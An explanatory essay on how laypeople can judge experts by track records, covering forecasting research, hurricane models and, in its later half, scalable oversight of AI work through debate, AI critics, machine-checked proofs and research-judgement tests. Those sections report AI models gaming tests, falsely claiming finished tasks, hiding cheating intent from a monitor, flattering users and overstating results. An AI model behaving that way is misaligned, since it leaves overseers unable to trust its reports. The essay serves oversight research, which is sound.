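Suppose an engineer has designed 300 footbridges and none has failed. This doesn't prove that the engineer's failure rate is zero, because someone with a low failure rate could easily have the same record. If each bridge fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* bridges all stand is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

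*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once *n* is more than about 30.

| Successes without a failure | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The engineer's record therefore shows a failure rate below roughly 1 per cent, which would be excellent for a doctor's diagnoses but is not enough for bridges. To show that their bridges fail no more often than the American average of about one in 4,700 a year, the engineer would need about 14,100 bridge-years without a failure, such as 300 bridges that had each stood for 47 years.

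The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the next case. If the engineer built all 300 footbridges from one drawing, in places that never flood, the record is almost no evidence of how well the design would withstand a flood.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

A genuine record of correct answers can still mislead people who choose it after seeing the results. If 1,024 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all ten right and ten will get nine. Someone who meets only the person with the perfect score could easily take them for an expert.

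Suppose that one of the 1,024 is an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. The expert has a 60 per cent chance of a perfect score, and the guessers will produce about one perfect score between them. So a person with a perfect score has only about a 37 per cent chance of being the expert. The remedy is to ask that person ten new questions. If they get them all right too, the probability rises to 99.7 per cent.

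### Scoring probabilities

Many experts give probabilities instead of saying yes or no. A forecaster who says there is a 70 per cent chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry, so a layperson has to look at many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they say 70 per cent, and likewise for the other probabilities they give.

Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25.

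Suppose that ten days look wet and it rains on nine of them, while another ten look dry and it rains on one.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain on wet-looking days | Chance of rain on dry-looking days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Skilled | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |

The cautious and skilled forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the skilled one's forecasts help people decide whether to take an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster tells rainy days from dry ones as well as the skilled one does, but scores slightly worse because of two days when they were certain and wrong. Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between people who answered equally hard questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

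### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the predictions of people who give opinions on politics for a living. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they barely outperformed someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33 per cent chance. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones, and experts did no better inside their own field than outside it.

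In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject some reviewers' conclusion that experts might as well be chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who are a better stand-in for laypeople than specialists from other fields are. They struggled to beat those specialists, and on matters such as changes of leader they struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates. A layperson would have gained by deferring to these experts, though probably no more than by consulting a table of how often such things had happened before.

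Thinking style made more difference to forecasters' accuracy than expertise did. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the better forecasters as drawing on many kinds of analysis and often saying "however", and the worse ones as more likely to say "moreover". A layperson can listen for this difference, but pundits could easily learn to say "however" without forecasting any better.

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10 and 90 per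 cent, so nobody could win by answering easy questions.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project picked out the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). The same method would also find the luckiest guessers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes a similar point, that superforecasters are by definition the people whose forecasts turned out well.

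Luck cannot be the whole explanation, because superforecasters have also done well on new questions. In 2024 they forecast for ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores people and AI systems on questions about the future, and came first, ahead of every AI model and the median forecast from members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that they were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better).

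### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI systems have since roughly caught up. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar websites.

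Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the institute is comparing people and machines on different questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. The firm has a financial interest in human forecasters, but both objections are sound, and the institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

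In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether ForecastBench entrants' records could be luck by comparing them with the market prices the entrants had seen before forecasting. A price reflects many people's bets, so an entrant can get a respectable record just by copying it. Even if none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 were better than the market, about 26 would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. After Dominus corrected for these chance passes, none had beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

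A comparison is fairer when people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting website Metaculus does this with a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
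|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is much too small to distinguish from luck. But Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better than the other. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

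de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks it is close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he could also point to a public leaderboard on which AI systems held five of the top ten places. On questions with answers due within months, laypeople now have about as much reason to trust the best AI forecasters as the best human ones.

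These results come from questions that nobody could yet answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, explains that most earlier claims of parity relied on questions whose answers were already known. The answer might have been in an AI system's training data or in a search result with the wrong date, and telling the system to pretend it doesn't know the answer does not work well.

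### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts give laypeople a record they can check within days. A forecaster predicts where the centre of a storm will be in five days, and the error is the distance from that point to where the centre is on that day.

In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, up to September 6, 2026, Google DeepMind's AI model had predicted storms' tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model in the comparison. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30 per cent five days ahead. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

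Google has an interest in saying so, but the error figures that Lowry reports come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* also quotes the center's finding that the model beat the official forecasts in the eastern Pacific in 2025, at two to five days ahead. This is especially good evidence because the center was reporting that its own forecasts were less accurate.

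The record supports trust in the model's track forecasts much more than in its other forecasts. In 2026, its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. In 2025, a European AI model was about as promising as DeepMind's on tracks, but its forecasts of strength were worse than using the averages of past storms. Anyone who trusted its strength forecasts because of its record on tracks would have been badly misled.

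Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped about. The official forecast shifted gradually east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because towns cannot keep starting and cancelling evacuations.

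The sample is also smaller than it looks, because forecasters issue new predictions for the same storm every few hours, and one misjudged wind pattern can make all of them wrong. Fifty forecasts of one hurricane are therefore much weaker evidence than one forecast of each of 50 hurricanes.

### When experts follow the best records

Goldman hoped that experts with proven records could identify other experts for everyone else. Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer model to show how this can fail even when everybody can see everybody's full record. In the model, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads:

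1. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and revises their confidence in six possible answers, from never to always. Some scientists do this more accurately than others.
2. Each predicts the next toss, and everyone sees the average Brier score of each scientist's predictions so far.
3. Each chooses the colleagues with the best scores and moves some way towards their average opinion.

Huang compared these scientists, who listened to the best predictors among their colleagues, with scientists who also ranked their colleagues by track record but formed their opinions only from their own tosses. The scientists who listened were less accurate on average, and the most respected among them were much less likely to be the most accurate.

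In the early rounds, some scientists have excellent records through luck. Others adopt their opinions, so the lucky scientists' mistakes spread. By the time the records are longer, everyone's beliefs are too similar for the records to distinguish between them. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and one scientist says 70 per cent while another says 72. Their expected Brier scores are 0.2100 and 0.2104. It would take about 8,000 tosses to distinguish a difference that small from chance, and the main simulations lasted 100.

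Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until they had 50 rounds of results before listening to anyone. It improved only modestly when half of them chose whom to listen to at random, because they sometimes listened to poor predictors.

Huang's model is very simple, and Huang notes that a similar one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman has a better outcome. The scientists in that model learn slowly whom to consult, so early luck has less influence. The harm in Huang's model came from scientists relying on good records too soon and then giving up the independent opinions that would have exposed a mistake, not from the records themselves. A layperson who asks which scientists their peers most respect should therefore also ask whether that respect rests on a few early successes.

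### From questions with answers to questions without

People often most want an expert's help with questions for which no record exists, such as how likely a nuclear war is this century. Forecasters have made many long-range predictions, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that these are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check precise ones may not survive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the risk of human extinction, because results come slowly and short-term events that could stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

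Suppose an expert has been right on 95 per cent of checkable yes-or-no questions, and you are 70 per cent sure that the same skill applies to a question nobody can check. If it doesn't apply, the expert is guessing and has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The overall probability that the expert is right is then 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50, or 81.5 per cent. A perfect record on a million more checkable questions would raise it only to 85 per cent, because you would still be 70 per cent sure that the skill applies.

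In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for forecasts about the next few years and about threats to humanity by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers and how large they thought the long-term risks were. The best short-term forecasters were on both sides of the disagreement about long-term risk, so a layperson could not have chosen a side by following them.

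This doesn't prove that a good short-term record is worthless as a guide to long-term judgement, because there was little skill to measure. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed very little, and individual forecasters generally failed to beat a rule of always predicting no change. But the results show that a good record can carry over poorly to a new subject. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

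Tetlock and colleagues had more encouraging results from forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy also fell faster for borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage. This suggests that a short-range record can be a guide to longer-range forecasts on the same subject. But the comparison covers only two subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and their forecasters rushed.

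An expert's past correct answers justify trusting an answer a layperson cannot check only if the layperson has evidence that whatever made the expert right before also produced the new answer. An astronomer's record of correct eclipse predictions supports a prediction for the year 3000, which nobody alive today will be able to check, because the same calculation produces all of them. The record does not support the astronomer's opinion about life on other planets, which does not come from that calculation.

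Sometimes the checked answers differ from the unchecked ones only in that someone has paid to check them. Suppose a laboratory diagnoses 10,000 tissue samples and sends 300 of them, chosen at random, for an expensive test that settles the answer. If the test finds no mistakes, the 3/n rule applies to the other 9,700 as well, so the laboratory's error rate is probably below 1 per cent. That conclusion would not follow if the laboratory had sent the 300 easiest samples.

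Where random checks are impossible, people can measure how fast accuracy falls as questions get harder or more distant. Hurricane forecasters know their average errors for forecasts one to five days ahead, so they can reasonably estimate the error at six days, but not at sixty. People can also record answers that nobody can check yet and wait for a way to check them. For example, DNA tests eventually showed that the expert was wrong about the bite mark used to convict Ray Krone.

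Laypeople can reject some answers without waiting to see what happens, because the answers contradict each other. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An expert who says 1 per cent for this year and 5 per cent for the century either expects the danger to fall sharply or has made a mistake. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since an expert who said 10 per cent a year would also pass this test if they calculated the chance for the century correctly.

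Experts may also be less careful when nobody will ever check their predictions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists have a career incentive to exaggerate the dangers they study, since this makes their work seem more important. A hurricane forecaster who exaggerated would soon have an embarrassing record, but someone who exaggerates a risk for the year 2100 will probably never have to explain the mistake.

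Even a superforecaster's estimate of the chance of human extinction this century deserves much less confidence than the same person's forecast of an event next year. There are no past human extinctions to sample, the causes may be new, and nobody will be left to score the forecast if extinction happens.

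## Checking AI work that exceeds the overseer's own competence

An overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether an AI system's work is correct and safe to act on. They often have to decide before anyone can see how the work turns out. If an AI system designs a new type of bridge, for example, the overseer has to decide whether the design is safe before any lorries cross it. The system's record on ordinary bridges may not be a reliable guide to the new type, but the overseer can also examine the design, even if they could never have produced it.

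Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. The example is a textbook on string theory, a branch of physics that very few people can follow. Someone who wants to know whether the book is accurate can read it and try to understand its claims, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors behind it. This is much the same as the distinction between checking a claim and checking its source. With an AI system, evaluating the process mostly means finding out how its developers trained and tested it.

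People's confidence in an output usually depends partly on how they assume it was produced. Carlsmith imagines a detective listening to Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The story is detailed and consistent, and the detective believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were vastly more intelligent than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a long and consistent technical report used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent weeks on the subject. An AI system can now write one in minutes, whether or not the findings are true.

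Some work is easy to check even when it is hard to produce. Few people can work out in their heads which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 does. An overseer can safely accept answers they can check like this, even from a far more capable system. Bridge designs and research papers are usually harder to check, so overseers need help checking them.

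### Splitting, criticising and debating

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help overseers judge work they could not judge alone. One method is to split the work into parts small enough to check. An overseer who can't assess a whole bridge design might be able to confirm the weight of the deck, then the force on one joint, and so on.

Small errors in checking add up. If a design has 100 parts and the overseer judges each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the overseer has only a 37 per cent chance of judging them all correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). The parts also have to cover everything that could go wrong. The outside reviewer of the Florida footbridge, for example, missed the fatal mistake because he did not check the joints.

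When work is split into parts for checking, some parts may be no easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute discuss an example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). It comes from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Deciding whether a new system is safe requires judging how relevant a given experiment on another AI system is, and experts can disagree about this even when it is the only question they are considering. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

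Another method is to have an AI critic look for faults. Confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. An overseer who would never notice that page 212 multiplies the traffic load by 1.25 can look up the design code and see that it requires 1.75. But the overseer learns much less when the critic finds nothing, because the design may be sound or the critic may have missed something.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the critic a reason to try hard. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and developers train each to win. Suppose one gives an argument of 1,000 steps, of which one is false. Its opponent can win by pointing to that step, so the judge has to check only that step. If the opponent finds the false step 90 per cent of the time, and the judge then recognises the error 95 per cent of the time,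 they will catch about 86 per cent of such errors. A judge who checked 50 steps at random would have only a 5 per cent chance of looking at the false one.

Debate works only if it is easier to expose a false argument than to construct one. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a debater could defeat it by making an argument so large and complex that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can say where. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step. Many real arguments about safety may not meet that condition.

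### Experiments with judges who know less

The early experiments on debate were encouraging. Irving and colleagues had an AI judge identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each picture. The judge did much better when two AI debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal.

Later experiments used questions about long stories that the judges could not read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers before human judges. They compared this with giving the judge a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters instead and compared their judges with judges who had no help.

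| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2018 | AI | 59%, seeing six random pixels | 89% |
| Stories, 2023 | People | 74%, with a single adviser | 84% |
| Stories, 2024 | People | 60%, with no help | 88% |
| Stories, 2024 | Weaker AI | 48%, with no help | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because persuasiveness helps a debater more when the debater is right.

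However, the judges in the story experiments lacked only information. They could have answered the questions by reading the story, and the debaters could show them passages that software had confirmed were genuine. Someone overseeing research in string theory can read all of it and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this difference in 2024, using weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as on questions in mathematics and science, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

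Carlsmith expects the same problem with people. He doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the work into small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points. String theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate research by an AI system far better at string theory than they are.

Results from 2025 are also mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 with the help of either two debating AI systems or one AI adviser. Judgements were about 10 per cent more accurate overall with debate than with a single adviser, and debate also helped sceptics of mainstream views, though by less. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how AI systems of different abilities performed against each other in four games that represent oversight. They then calculated how often an overseer would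 succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on the scale used for chess players, a gap at which the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven. The overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time at finding a flaw the stronger system had hidden in computer code. These calculations come from simple games, but they suggest that oversight becomes much less dependable as the gap grows.

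AI critics have done well at finding ordinary mistakes. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time, and it found more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

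### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best case for relying on work beyond one's own competence. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts a proof, it does not matter whether an AI system found it by a method nobody understands or whether it is too long for anyone to read. The reader has to trust only the kernel, which is short enough that other programmers have written their own versions to check it against.

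Suppose a company publishes 700 mathematics papers written by an AI system, and 45 per cent of them come with proof code that a computer can check. The next day, the company withdraws three of the other papers because of a mistake.

That leaves almost 400 papers without such code, and a mathematician has to read these to find out whether they are right. We can't infer much from the three withdrawals about how many mistakes remain, because nobody could have read all the papers carefully in a day. But if mathematicians thoroughly checked 60 of the remaining papers, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 5 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule.

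The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that two quantities, *a* and *b*, are always equal, and writes the formal statement as *a − b = 0*. In ordinary arithmetic this means the same thing, but Lean's whole numbers cannot be negative, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. The statement is then true whenever *a* is less than or equal to *b*. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of it, and a reader who did not know this rule would think the two quantities were equal.

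The reader therefore still has to judge the statement and every definition it relies on. These are usually much shorter than the proof, and there are good ways to test them. Someone can prove that a definition gives the right results in familiar cases. Two people can also write the statement separately and have the computer check that the two versions are equivalent. For a famous problem, many mathematicians may already have checked the wording. Judging the statement is much harder when an AI system has invented the definitions too.

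A valid proof about the physical world can also mislead if it relies on a wrong figure. The designers of the Florida footbridge miscalculated the force on a joint, and the bridge would still have fallen if a computer had checked a flawless proof that the joint could withstand the force they calculated.

### Judging research

AI systems are also very good at some scientific questions that have definite answers. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent of the final answers right, for less than $3 a problem. But researchers also have to decide which problems are worth studying, and there are no known correct answers to check those decisions against.

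Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. They built the test in four steps:

1. An AI model wrote several proposals in response to each of a set of research questions.
2. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from one to five. For each question, four researchers worked alone at first.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
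4. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences about which a researcher felt strongly confident, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

In 60 per cent of cases, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Guessing at random would score 50 per cent, and the margin of error was about ten points either way, so even this model may have been little better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

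The researchers did not agree with each other very well either. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would share the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent before the discussions and filtering. If two researchers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 77 per cent agreement means that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate.

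*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would lead to useful research. A model would lose marks for seeing a problem that all the researchers had missed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The test is therefore weak evidence that models have poor judgement, but it gives overseers no reason to defer to a model's opinion about which research to pursue.

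Models do much better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and compared their results with the best attempts by 24 human experts. Each model chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while another AI system wrote the code. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 reached that score at about a thirtieth of the cost.

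Carlsmith's account of why some research is easier to evaluate fits this contrast. At one extreme, evaluators only need to see whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or planning for future AI systems, they can only think and argue about the work, and people have a much weaker record of settling questions that way.

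Most jobs combine easier and harder requirements. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They add that every task would still have needed revision, and that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

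GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report would have believed it. To catch the mistake, an overseer would have to look at the failed runs, but would not need to be a better researcher than GPT-6 Astra.

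Epoch tested six models in a second round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An overseer who chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed a large difference. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to criticise its own work or that of a similar model, since agreement between sources that share mistakes is weak evidence that the work is correct.

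Overstated reports are easier to catch when somebody can measure the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and the other 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports, but Epoch could check the reports against the measured improvement. A reader of a philosophical argument has no such measurement to check it against.

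### Five reasons that AI errors may be harder to spot

Several AI researchers have proposed that AI systems do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. This research would lead to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues think that even if the AI systems doing the research do not sabotage it, the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong, because it depends on judgements that people often get wrong and cannot easily check.

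Human research has this problem too, but they give five reasons to think that AI research will make it worse:

1. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that people don't notice.
2. AI systems make mistakes that a person would not. For example, one might save a test for secret goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model taking the test what the test was for. Reviewers may not think of looking for such mistakes.
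3. Copies of one AI system share the same training and may all make the same mistake. Ten papers could then seem to support a conclusion separately when they all depend on one false assumption.
4. AI systems can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers may have to hurry, and will find it harder to see how the papers depend on each other.
5. Making a very advanced AI system safe may require arguments that no human can follow.

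Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Overseers could partly address the fourth by asking for a few decisive experiments instead of thousands of papers, though Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone then has to choose which experiments matter. The fifth is about future research, and machine-checked proofs show that people can sometimes safely accept an argument they can't follow. But nobody knows how to state formally that an AI system has no secret goals, so proofs may be unavailable where they would be most useful.

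The first reason is the most important, because an AI system could make fewer mistakes than people do and still have more of them go undetected. Suppose human researchers write 100 papers, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving four undetected. An AI system writes another 100, of which only ten are wrong. If reviewers catch fewer than six of those ten, more wrong papers go undetected than in the human set.

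| Who wrote the 100 papers | Wrong | Caught by reviewers | Wrong papers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 20 | 16 | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |
| An AI system whose mistakes are as easy to see as human ones | 10 | 8 | 2 of 92 (2.2%) |
| An AI system whose mistakes are the kind reviewers miss | 10 | 3 | 7 of 97 (7.2%) |

The overseer sees only how many papers the reviewers rejected. The last row shows just three rejections, so the system that leaves the most errors looks like the best researcher.

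### Does training on approval teach persuasion?

There is direct evidence that training can make an AI's mistakes harder for people to spot. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained AI models to win human approval when answering questions about long texts and writing computer programs. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were no more accurate. People became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about the texts, and about 18 points more likely to accept a wrong program. Some of the trained models' programs passed the simple tests that people tried but failed more thorough ones. People with more time or an AI critic might have done better, but overseers who face a large volume of AI research will often be short of time too.

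A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The flattery was so obvious that users complained within days, but they would find it much harder to notice a model that made weak evidence sound slightly stronger.

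Training a system against a checker can also hide bad behaviour. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on its tasks. The model stopped writing down its intention but kept cheating.

Recent models still make plenty of errors that people can catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 per cent of the time. Researchers could measure this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but on a real research problem an overseer may not know whether a solution exists.

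Khan's debate experiment seems to show the opposite, since more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But those debaters faced an opponent who could answer them, whereas the people in Wen's experiment heard only one side. This suggests that overseers should be especially wary of a persuasive AI report if no person or AI has had both the ability and an incentive to argue against it.

### The case for optimism

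Carlsmith takes these problems seriously but is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He points out that it would be enough, at first, for AI systems to do a great deal of alignment research as well as the best human experts do. Overseers wouldn't yet need to evaluate research far beyond human ability, and people already evaluate each other's research at the expert level. He concedes that people usually have good reason to think their colleagues are honestly trying to do good work, and may not have the same reason to trust an AI system.

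He also thinks much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can repeat experiments on AI systems quickly and examine their inner workings far more easily than neuroscientists can examine a brain. AI companies also have a strong commercial interest in learning to evaluate difficult work, because the difficulty of evaluation also makes medicine and engineering hard to automate. Sherburn's results support this part of the argument, since models are already excellent at choosing experiments that improve a score.

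Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is still the difficulty. He hopes that AI systems could first do a huge amount of experimental research on oversight, which would help people evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, working with the model, can reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and count how many people find them with and without AI help. Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, so the two sides largely agree on what evidence would settle their dispute.

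They disagree more about what happens if the overseers are wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Their mistake did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not get a second chance, because people could discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after a dangerous system was in use. Carlsmith also accepts that such errors may be far more costly than errors in other research. A method that lets through one false result in 20 might therefore be good enough for most of science but much too weak for safety assessments.

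Planted errors can show when a method of oversight is too weak. If overseers with AI help miss 15 of 50 planted errors, they should not rely on that method to approve a dangerous system. If they find all 50, then by the 3/*n* rule they probably miss fewer than 6 per cent of similar errors. But they may miss more of the AI's own errors, because training on human approval may make those harder to spot than the planted ones.

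## Deferring to an AI because of how it was trained and tested

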